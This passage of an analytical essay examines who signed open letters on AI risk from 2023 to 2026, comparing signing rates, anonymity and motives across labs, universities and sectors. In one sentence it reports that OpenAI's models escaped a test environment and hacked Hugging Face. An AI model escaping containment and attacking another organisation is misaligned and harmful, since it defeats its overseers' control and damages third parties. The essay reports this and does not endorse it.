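| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous, compared with two of the seven who had left. This is what one would expect if signing openly was most costly for people who still worked there. The letter itself mentions reasonable fears of retaliation. But thirteen people are too few for a firm comparison between companies, and four employees were a tiny part of OpenAI's staff. (Anonymity was also an issue for lab employees who signed a letter in 2026.)

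The named DeepMind signatories did not all take the same professional risk by signing. Ramana Kumar had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement while working at DeepMind, but had left by the time he signed this letter. Neel Nanda still worked there. He explained that he had no particular criticism of his employers but wanted to make clear that the demands applied to every lab, so his signature was less of a challenge to his own company than it might appear.

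Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the letter was a serious mistake. He said that lab employees had always been free to voice worries about AI risk in public, with their leaders' support, and that the only firm limit was a ban on sharing confidential information. He feared that if safety staff had more freedom to disclose it, product teams would stop trusting them. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with the last point. Colleagues there had invited her into discussions about product launches, knowing that her concerns might delay them.

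Achiam's account is consistent with the anonymous signatures because they concern different kinds of speech. An OpenAI employee who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 was agreeing with their chief executive, while the employees who signed the right-to-warn letter a year later were accusing companies like theirs of silencing people. A lab can tolerate talk about the dangers of AI in general while discouraging talk about the dangers of its own conduct. The number of lab employees who sign a general warning is therefore weak evidence of how many would sign a specific complaint.

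### What about universities?

Professors do not usually have to worry about stock or exit agreements, but they have careers, grants and reputations to protect. There is much less evidence about how these pressures affect professors than about how employers affect staff at AI labs.

Tenure protects established professors from dismissal, so they should risk less than junior academics by signing a controversial statement. The extinction statement allows a rough check. Of the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's later list, 22 are people listed only at universities or public institutes. Four of these are assistant professors, who typically don't have tenure yet, and another four are emeritus professors, who no longer need it. So lacking tenure didn't stop everyone from signing, though it may have stopped some. These 50 names can't show whether it did, because the Center put well-known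 people first, and well-known academics tend to be senior. A proper test would compare the signing rates of junior and senior professors in the same departments.

AI professors may also depend on companies for research money, computing power or jobs for their students, and some work for them part-time. They might have found it easier to sign a statement signed by the leaders of three labs than a letter asking those labs to pause. Money from donors who care about AI safety could have the opposite effect. The lists don't record signers' funding, so they can't show how large either effect was.

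The Center openly acknowledged the third pressure, fear of how colleagues would react. In its introduction to the extinction statement, it wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to overcome this obstacle and to create "common knowledge", meaning that people who share a concern know that others share it too. Dan Hendrycks told Roose, a reporter at The New York Times, that even many people in AI believed there were only "a handful of doomers", but that many in fact had concerns in private.

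If he was right, the statement should have reduced the problem it was designed to solve, because a professor who feared looking foolish could now point to Hinton and Bengio. The number of academics on the list did keep growing, although publicity and further invitations could explain that just as well. Some critics soon complained of the opposite pressure. In InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, the writer Daniel Jeffries called AI risk "a status game" in which people sign to make themselves look good. Both could be true at different times, since voicing an unpopular fear is less risky once many others have done it.

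The head of a department can also set an example. Most of the Mila signatories on the early version of the pause letter were students, and Bengio, who ran the institute, had also signed it. The students may have admired him, shared his views from the start, or thought that signing would please him. Lajoie and Sridhar's criticism of the extinction statement shows that people at Mila could disagree with him in public, but doing so would have been harder for a student who needed his recommendation.

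### Did lab leaders sign for publicity or favourable rules?

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei didn't have to fear their bosses when they signed the extinction statement, but critics had other reasons to suspect them of insincerity. One suspicion was that they were advertising how powerful their products were by saying that AI could end the world. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* raises this suspicion in its headline. The other was *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. An expensive licence for advanced AI, for example, would be a nuisance to OpenAI but might shut out a smaller competitor.

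Alternatively, the executives may have signed because they were worried. The two explanations lead to different predictions about some things and nearly the same predictions about others.

| | If they signed for publicity or favourable rules | If they signed because they were worried | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | They sign warnings that cost their companies nothing and avoid costly ones | They sign warnings but may reject remedies they think would fail | The heads of the three labs signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter |
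| Junior staff | Few sign unless it helps the company, and few criticise it | People at many levels sign, and some accept a personal cost | Researchers and engineers signed, and a few lab employees also signed texts their employers disliked |
| Earlier statements | Warnings start when there is a product to sell or a law to influence | Warnings start earlier | Some leaders had warned of extinction years before |
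| Meta | It seeks the same publicity, unless the expected rules would favour its rivals | Its people are less worried, or follow leaders who are | Nobody from Meta was on the first list |

The executives' own signatures fit both explanations. Signing the statement required no sacrifice from them, as Jeffries complained, and did not commit them to anything. Their refusal to sign the pause letter looks self-serving, but a sincerely worried person could also have refused for the reasons Hassabis gave.

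Their dealings with governments are similarly ambiguous. In the weeks before the statement, Altman asked the US Senate to regulate AI. TIME reported that he had also objected to the European Union's proposed rules. A company seeking favourable rules would do both, but so would somebody who sincerely wanted regulation and thought the European draft was bad.

Earlier statements are stronger evidence of sincerity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer on the forum LessWrong in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither man had a chatbot to advertise or a law to influence at the time. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI recruited researchers and donors partly by promising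 to make a dangerous technology safe, so the warning was useful to Altman from the start. That is plausible, but it uses a much broader idea of publicity than selling a product, and it doesn't explain why Legg would give such a warning on a small internet forum.

The leaders' later statements are harder to judge. Mowshowitz quotes a 2024 New York Magazine article, which argued that AI executives had stopped talking about the end of the world once investors wanted to hear about business software, and concluded that "The apocalypse was just another pitch." He objects that all its examples come from OpenAI and that Anthropic still took the danger seriously. Others also kept warning, including Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the statement as head of Inflection AI and later moved to Microsoft. In November 2025 he said that AI systems able to improve endlessly and choose their own purposes "must be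 avoided at all costs", according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations by the campaign group ControlAI. The change in Altman's tone is some reason to doubt that he meant everything he said in 2023, although he may have sincerely changed his mind.

The best evidence against a purely cynical explanation comes from people with less power. Many of the lab employees who signed the extinction statement were researchers and engineers, not executives. Equity could have given them a reason to make their company look powerful too, but it can't explain why three DeepMind researchers had already signed a letter asking labs like theirs to stop, or why Kokotajlo was ready to lose his equity so that he could speak freely. It also can't explain why Hinton signed after leaving Google, or why many academics without a company post signed. These cases don't show what Altman or Hassabis believed,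 but they do show that people who work on AI, or used to, can fear it without a commercial motive.

Motives can also be mixed. An executive may think extinction is a real danger, believe their own lab is most likely to avoid it, and enjoy the publicity. Readers cannot tell from a signature how much each motive mattered.

#### Why was nobody from Meta on the list?

TIME called Meta's absence notable because the company's AI division was close to the cutting edge. If AI companies talk about extinction to look powerful, it is hard to explain why Meta passed up the publicity. Its absence is easier to explain if they do so to encourage regulation that favors them. Meta shared the inner workings of its language models with outside researchers, and strict controls on powerful models might have threatened that approach while protecting rivals who kept their models private. This would give Meta a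 commercial reason to stay away. But LeCun's disagreement is a simpler explanation for why its AI leadership did not sign, and he has defended his view so often and so bluntly that it seems unlikely he was merely following company policy.

It is less obvious why nobody below him signed the extinction statement. Meta employed many AI researchers, and some of them were probably worried. A few Meta employees had signed the pause letter, so they were willing to put their names to a public warning.

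The pattern across companies suggests that leaders affected how many employees signed. Each of the three labs whose chief executives signed had at least twice as many signatories as Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or the parts of Google outside DeepMind, whose chief executives did not sign. Employees may have felt safer signing once their boss had, or the Center may have reached staff through their bosses. The labs may also have hired people who already shared their founders' fears. At Meta, all three factors could have reduced the number of signatures even if nobody told employees not to sign.

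## What does a letter open only to lab employees show?

Comparing labs requires knowing how many people at each one could have signed, which the two lists from 2023 don't show. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the pacing letter from here on. It was meant only for employees of such companies, so their headcounts roughly indicate how many people could have signed. This makes it possible to estimate a rough signing rate for individual labs, though the letter provides no evidence about universities.

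### What the signatories asked for

The letter came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical tools and governance methods "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

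The signatories asked for the means to slow down in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) made this clear, but other coverage did not. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, summarised the letter as urging the government to slow AI down so that safety measures could catch up.

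Some signatories want AI development to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

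Others had doubts about the tools themselves. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the 2024 right-to-warn letter a serious mistake, signed this one but hoped the new rules would not become excessive.

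In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter for asking for about as much as it could without losing signatories. He also thought it showed that many lab employees are "terrified of what might happen next". That claim goes further than the text, which says that a dangerous acceleration is a real risk and that its size is hard to predict. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely could sign the letter as a precaution.

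### Who could sign

The letter describes its signatories as "employees of frontier AI companies". The two nonprofits that helped organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, seem to have interpreted this loosely. On launch day the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a plain-text copy of the list. It includes a consultant to Anthropic, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI and several people at Inherent and Thinking Machines, which are much smaller than the best-known labs. Employees could sign even if their jobs had nothing to do with building AI, and the list also includes recruiters, salespeople, a lawyer at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta.

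| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 | Of these, anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| **Total** | **1,134** | **267** | **24%** |

(The anonymous signatories of each company are a hand count, but they add up to the published total.)

The number of signatories grew quickly at first. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 the day after the launch, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* reported 1,293 before the end of July. The new signatories included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, now head of Safe Superintelligence, who had both signed the extinction statement in 2023. Sutskever warned that a badly designed system for pacing AI "can make things worse".

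The organisers put well-known people first and then seem to have mixed the companies together. Anthropic had 47% of the full list and OpenAI 29%, but the two had similar numbers among the first hundred names on the launch-day list. Of those hundred, 31 are from OpenAI, 29 from Anthropic, 20 from Google and 11 from Meta. Near the end of the named entries, almost everyone works for Anthropic or OpenAI.

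#### Anonymous signatures

An anonymous entry shows the person's employer but no job title. The text of the letter does not explain how the organisers checked signatories' employers, or whether they knew who the anonymous signatories were. They knew at least one real name that they did not print. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" appears under that name, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he signed with his real name but the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler". A few other entries, such as "Jun" at Google and "Shu" at Anthropic, give only one name, so the 867 "named" signatories include some whom an outsider could not identify.

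False anonymous entries would be much harder to notice than the forged celebrity names on the pause letter, because no named person could object. Leaving out the anonymous entries doesn't change the order of the companies: 405 named signatories from Anthropic, 272 from OpenAI, 124 from Google and 51 from Meta.

The share of signers who stayed anonymous may also be a sign of pressure at work. It was highest at Google, which did not endorse the letter. When asked about the letter, the company said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Google employees may have been less sure than people at OpenAI or Anthropic that their bosses approved.

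The other companies don't fit this explanation as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, but almost a quarter of his employees who signed stayed anonymous. The share of anonymous signatories was lower at Meta, where the chief executive publicly took the opposite side that day. Fear of a boss is only one reason to hide a name. Some people don't want strangers to find them online or a political statement to follow them to their next job. Anthropic may also have more anonymous signatories because a larger share of its staff signed, including people who would never have signed anything in public.

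### Andrew Trask's signing rates

On the evening of the launch, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories from each of three companies by the number of employees it had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz quotes his figures. The last column below counts only the named signatories on the launch-day list and uses the same headcounts.

| Company | Signatories | LinkedIn headcount | Trask's signing rate | Named signatories only |
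|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| **Total** | **1,095** | **26,259** | **4%** | **3.1%** |

On these figures, Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees and about five times as likely as Google DeepMind employees. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" among staff at rival companies. The signatories agree on the request, but about 96% of the employees in Trask's total had not signed. Some of them may also agree with it, so the signing rate is only a minimum for the share who do.

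#### Are the numbers of signatories right?

Trask counted signatories by searching the web page for each company's name, a quick method that can count the same person twice. Ian McKenzie's entry, for example, reads "Research Engineer, Google DeepMind, Google", and people who left comments may appear again beside their comments. The search would also count Anthropic's consultant, who might not be in the company's headcount.

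These errors hardly matter. With the launch-day counts of 533, 330 and 191, the rates are 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%.

#### Are the headcounts right?

LinkedIn's figures come from people's own profiles, so they include some contractors, interns and former employees who haven't updated their page, and they miss employees without a profile. But only a very large error would explain the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's signing rates. If Anthropic's headcount is correct, the rates would match only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the number on LinkedIn.

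Trask's two figures for Google are a bigger problem, because they probably cover different groups of people. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the headcount of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at nearly 200,000. Trask's figure of 10,219 must therefore describe a small part of the company, which Mowshowitz took to be DeepMind. But the signatories come from all over Google. They include Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer who also signed the 2023 pause letter, and a security officer at Google Cloud who works with media companies.

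The list doesn't show how many of the Google signatories work at DeepMind. Nearly all of them are listed with "Google" as their employer, even those, like Victoria Krakovna, who appear in the 2023 lists as DeepMind employees. Job titles help a little. Of the 124 named Google signatories in the table, about 58 have titles that suggest research, about 35 have other titles, mostly in software engineering, and the rest give no title.

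If all 199 people in Trask's count worked at DeepMind, its signing rate would be 1.9%. If only the 58 with research titles did, it would be about 0.6%. The true rate is probably in between, since some of the engineers and anonymous signatories must work at DeepMind too. The 199 signatories are 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 people at Google, but most of those people have nothing to do with frontier AI and may never have heard of the letter.

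So Google's signing rate is well below Anthropic's however you calculate it. The gap between DeepMind and OpenAI is less certain, because their rates would be the same if all the Google signatories worked at DeepMind and LinkedIn had overstated DeepMind's size by about 70%.

#### What if only researchers counted?

A recruiter's signature doesn't show what AI researchers think, but we can't use the list to calculate a rate for researchers alone at Anthropic or OpenAI, because so many people at both have the title "Member of Technical Staff" or no title. Trask's headcounts also don't separate researchers from other employees.

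But it is possible to work out how the rates would change:

> researchers' signing rate = company's signing rate × (researchers' share of signatories ÷ researchers' share of staff)

If researchers make up a larger share of signatories than of staff, they signed at a higher rate than the company as a whole. This is likely at all three companies, and Mowshowitz noticed that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior people. If researchers and engineers made up 90% of signatories and 60% of staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, their signing rates would be about 15% at Anthropic and 5% at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate would still be about three times OpenAI's.

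Staffing differences could explain the whole gap only if the two companies employed very different mixes of people. For example, if researchers and engineers were 60% of the staff at Anthropic but only 20% at OpenAI, about 15% of them would have signed at each company. OpenAI is larger and may well employ proportionally more salespeople and support staff, but a difference that large seems unlikely. A smaller difference could still explain part of the gap.

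### Did the companies' support produce the gap?

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic posted that its research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI posted that AI development may one day accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so. Employees of these two companies who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employers. Of OpenAI's 330 signatories, 272 gave a name, whereas all four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter stayed anonymous.

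Sam Altman did more than endorse the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported him as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he credits OpenAI researchers. If a few researchers helped draft the letter, that was ordinary petition organising. If the company's leadership helped write it, the signatories were closer to supporting company policy, and OpenAI could have made sure the letter asked for nothing it would refuse to do. Altman's name is not among the executives at the top of the launch-day list.

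The public endorsements came too late to explain most of the signatures. Metz and Ghaffary note that employees had been circulating the petition before it was published, and 1,134 people had signed by the evening of the launch. The list grew by another 159 names, or 14%, before the end of July. If thousands of employees had been waiting for their employers' permission, it would probably have grown more. But staff may have known privately that their leaders approved, especially at Anthropic, which had already argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development.

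Amodei's signature could also have mattered more than a company's post on social media. As this would predict, the signing rate was highest at the company whose chief executive signed, lower at the one that only endorsed the letter, and lowest at the one that did neither. Three companies are far too few to test this, though, and they differ in other ways. People who worry about losing control of AI may prefer to work for Anthropic. Anthropic also has about half as many employees on LinkedIn as OpenAI, so a message could spread through it more easily. If the organisers reached everyone at Anthropic but only a third of OpenAI's employees, there would be roughly the threefold gap that Trask found even if employees at both companies were equally likely to agree with the letter and be willing to sign it.

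The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) describes critics' familiar suspicion that big labs back safety letters to keep out competitors. It also quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." His complaint fits Amodei better than it fits a research engineer, who can't stop a company by stopping work. According to the letter, competition keeps every company from slowing down alone. This may be true, but it also gives executives who don't want to slow down a convenient excuse.

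#### Meta's leaders disagreed in public

Meta is the clearest case of employees signing without their chief executive's support. On the day of the launch, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talking about AI in a way he called "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter and wrote that society might not be ready for the speed of AI progress. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, also signed.

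Nobody from Meta was on the first list of signatories to the extinction statement, which LeCun's opposition may explain. Three years later, 62 people from the company signed the pacing letter, most of them by name, including Meta's chief scientist. This is some evidence that employees follow the scientists who lead their field at work rather than the chief executive. The difference could also be due to access, because any employee could sign the pacing letter, while the Center for AI Safety had been more selective. Trask did not calculate a signing rate for Meta, and 62 people are a tiny part of a company that size.

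Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is missing altogether. Mowshowitz called it the only conspicuous absence.

### A letter about military AI reverses the order

Five months earlier, Google employees made up a large majority of the signatories on another letter, so a general dislike of signing letters probably doesn't explain why so few of them signed this one.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon then tried to get Google and OpenAI to allow these uses. Employees of the two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the demands. The letter argued that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers said they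 were independent of any AI company or political group. Axios reported that they verified signatures but let signatories stay anonymous.

From the start, far more signatories worked at Google than at OpenAI. Axios counted more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on 27 February. A little later, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatories, almost 400 of them from Google. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives the most detailed later breakdown. The site is not a strong source, but its proportions are close to Engadget's.

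| Company | "We Will Not Be Divided", about the start of March 2026 | Pacing letter, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 573 | 191 |
| OpenAI | 93 | 330 |
| Google signatories for each one at OpenAI | 6.2 | 0.6 |

The number of signatures eventually reached nearly a thousand after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

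This comparison follows the same two companies from one letter to the next, so it doesn't require headcounts. Between March and July, the number of Google signatories fell by two-thirds and the number at OpenAI more than tripled. The ratio of Google to OpenAI signatures was about ten times as high on the military letter as on the pacing letter. Changes in staff size can't explain this, because even if OpenAI had doubled in size over those five months, a fivefold difference would remain.

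The subject is the most obvious explanation. Military contracts concern people throughout Google, whereas the automation of AI research mainly worries those who work on frontier models, so the Google signatories in February may have come from a much larger pool. But some of Google's AI specialists cared about military uses too. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* cites a New York Times report that more than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

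In February, employees were also asking their own bosses to turn down a powerful customer, and only about half of the signatories had given their names when Engadget counted. In July they were addressing the government, and 76% of the signatories from Google and OpenAI gave theirs. OpenAI's endorsement would help explain why more of its staff signed the second letter, but Google's neutral statement in July can't explain why fewer of its staff did, because it didn't tell anyone not to sign.

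A company's signing rate on one letter is therefore a poor guide to how worried its staff are about AI in general. Someone who saw only the February letter might have concluded that Google employees were the most concerned in the industry, while the July letter alone might have led them to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's only figure is 9.8% on the July letter, because the February letter was for staff at Google and OpenAI. That rate could reflect unusual concern about automated AI research or a workforce that readily signs letters its leaders support.

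## Do the same sectors also sign rival or stronger statements?

Google and OpenAI changed places between the text on military AI and the one on automated research. The 2023 sector totals could depend just as heavily on how the two texts were worded. Professors and company staff also signed at least five other statements about AI, including one that denies AI threatens humanity's existence, so we learn little from finding both groups on a list. Following the same people from one text to the next is more informative. The best-known professors on the extinction statement later called for a ban on superintelligence, while the heads of the three frontier labs did not.

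### Statements that answered the 2023 warnings

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 19 people who had led or were about to lead the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a letter offering "a balanced perspective". They praised AI's uses in cancer screening and weather forecasting, and listed risks such as errors, bias, and the loss of privacy and jobs. They mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. They asked governments to fund research on large models, and companies to give university researchers access to their models. Most of the signatories worked at universities, so they were partly asking for help for researchers like themselves.

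The terms of office printed beside the names cover 1999 to 2026 without a gap, so everyone who had led the society since 1999 signed, as did the president-elect. The signing rate among those 14 people is 100%, and so is the minimum agreement rate if they all meant what they signed. No other list discussed here provides as much information about the group it came from. But the group is tiny, and the text is mild enough that people who disagree about extinction could all sign it. Bart Selman of Cornell signed this letter, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed this letter and the extinction statement.

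A British letter contradicted the warnings more directly. BCS, the UK's professional body for information technology, invited signatures from 7 June 2023 and published the letter on 18 July. BCS's *The future of AI* declares that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it. The signatories wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that BCS had 1,374 signatures by 14 July, most of them from people based in the UK.

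The BCS letter can't show what "the tech community" believes, although BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, told the press that it did. BCS has around 70,000 members, and at most 2% of them signed. BCS wrote and circulated the letter itself, and a dozen of the 55 signatories it named hold posts there.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organised the third statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It came out at the end of October 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The statement argues that public access to AI models makes the technology safer, and that it is naive at best to think only tight company control can protect society. It says openness "needs to be a global priority", much the same phrase the Center for AI Safety had used about extinction. It has 1,821 signatures, and Mozilla prints 82 of the names on the main page.

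The table below uses the same coding rules as the earlier counts. The BCS row is the least precise because many of its signatories list several roles.

| Names counted | University or public research institute | Company | Nonprofit, government, other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI letter, all 19 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| BCS letter, 55 of 1,374 | about 19 | about 19 | about 17 |
| Mozilla statement, 82 of 1,821 | 18 | 26 | 38 |

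Professors and AI executives signed statements that reject the idea of an existential threat or support open models, and professors and AI executives also signed the extinction statement. But their companies differ. None of the 82 people on Mozilla's main page works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Two work for Meta, three for Mistral, a French developer of openly available models, and two for Hugging Face, which hosts such models. These three companies had a commercial reason to defend openness. Grouping all companies into one sector hides this division because it counts Meta and OpenAI together.

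Universities were divided too. Irina Rish and Blake Richards of Mila signed Mozilla's statement, while Yoshua Bengio, who ran Mila, signed both of the 2023 warnings. Several people who had criticised or declined to sign the warnings are also among the 82, including Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Arvind Narayanan. Their signatures are a public record of what they wanted instead, which their absence from the warnings doesn't show.

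But this statement does not contradict the extinction statement, and at least two people signed both: Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, and Bruce Schneier. Schneier signed this one five months after resolving to avoid group statements, so his resolution does not reliably predict which later statements he would refuse to sign.

### Stronger and more specific demands

Two statements from the autumn of 2025 go further than the extinction statement. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had prepared it. The signatories ask governments to agree on uses and behaviours of AI that every country would prohibit. They suggest candidates, such as mass surveillance and designing biological weapons, but leave the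 choice to governments.

About 200 prominent politicians and scientists backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch. The organisers list the most prominent supporters separately, and their page for the others, *Individual Signatories*, begins with 227 "initial signatories". About 83 of these (37%) are academics, roughly half the academic share on the extinction statement of May 2023, and directors and staff of nonprofits make up much of the difference. Thirty-nine (17%) work for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, the same share as on the extinction statement.

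The second, stronger text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Unlike the pause letter, the statement sets no end date and does not cover less capable systems.

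Published totals for the October 2025 superintelligence statement range from more than 50,000 signatures to more than 110,000, the figure given by the campaign group PauseAI. One copy of the Future of Life Institute's page has 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by another campaign group, Ekō. None of these totals can be divided by sector, but the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts signatories among the staff of eight AI companies. It found 15 current employees of the three frontier labs, none of them in the companies' leadership.

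| Employer | Extinction statement, 31 May 2023 | Red Lines, individual signatories | Superintelligence statement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 33 | 17 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| **Total** | **58** | **29** | **15** |

(The Red Lines column includes one DeepMind engineer who signed after the initial group.)

The three labs grew considerably between 2023 and 2025, so the share of their staff who signed must have fallen even more steeply than these numbers. Anthropic's total fell least, and it moved from last place to first by one name. The institute may also have missed some people, since it had tens of thousands of names to search and not every signatory lists an employer.

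Nine months later, 1,054 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the pacing letter, about 70 times as many as the institute had found on the superintelligence statement. The letter asked only for the means to slow down, two of the companies backed it, and it circulated among their staff before publication. A statement's wording, including what it demands of the companies, surely affects whether their employees sign, but so do recruitment and permission from employers.

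Of the eight companies the institute checked, only the Chinese developer Z.ai had a chief executive who had signed the superintelligence statement, which asks for a prohibition. He is Peng Zhang, and the company's founder, Jie Tang, had signed the Red Lines call. A company some way behind the leading developers might lose less from a prohibition, but the signatures don't show why either man signed. The institute found no signatories from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

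### Following the same people

All six people in the next table signed the extinction statement. Three headed frontier labs at the time, and the other three are among the best-known AI professors on the list.

| Signatory | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pacing letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | no | yes | not eligible |
| Yoshua Bengio | yes | yes | not eligible |
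| Stuart Russell | yes | yes | not eligible |
| Sam Altman | no | no | not reported |
| Demis Hassabis | no | no | not reported |
| Dario Amodei | no | no | yes |

(The table leaves out the Red Lines call because people this well known would probably be on its separate list. None of the six is among the named signatories of the AAAI letter, the BCS letter or Mozilla's statement, but only AAAI's leaders could sign the first.)

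The six appeared to agree in May 2023, when they all signed the extinction statement. All three professors later signed the superintelligence statement, but none of the three chief executives did. Sector totals can't show this split. Totals for the extinction statement count a professor who wants a prohibition the same as an executive who doesn't. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement, so the choices of six people make no visible difference to its tens of thousands of signatures.

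Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, called Altman's absence "striking" because he had signed earlier warnings. It is less surprising given that he had declined to sign the pause letter, the only earlier text in the table that asked his company to stop anything. Amodei's record follows the same pattern, though he also signed a letter asking for the tools to slow AI down. As in 2023, both men's choices could reflect either sincere worry or commercial interest.

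#### Changed views

Hinton is the only one of the six whose signatures suggest he changed his mind. In 2023 he thought a pause made no sense because the research would continue in China, but in 2025 he signed a call for a prohibition. He may have come to think that countries could agree on a prohibition, or he may have objected only to stopping the systems of 2023.

The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the breadth of the superintelligence statement's support "demonstrates that opinions are changing". The signatures of Bengio, Russell, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu don't show this, because all five had already called for a pause in 2023. To show a change, the Center would have to point to signers who, like Hinton, had previously turned down a similar request. Opinions may well have changed among the politicians, religious leaders and celebrities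 who were new to such lists, but showing that would require other evidence of their earlier views.

Signatories still disagreed about what they were signing. In the institute's press release, reproduced by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He read it as a demand for adequate safety measures. If Altman or Hassabis read it as an indefinite ban, the gap between them and Russell may be smaller than the table suggests.

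#### Were company staff really less willing to sign?

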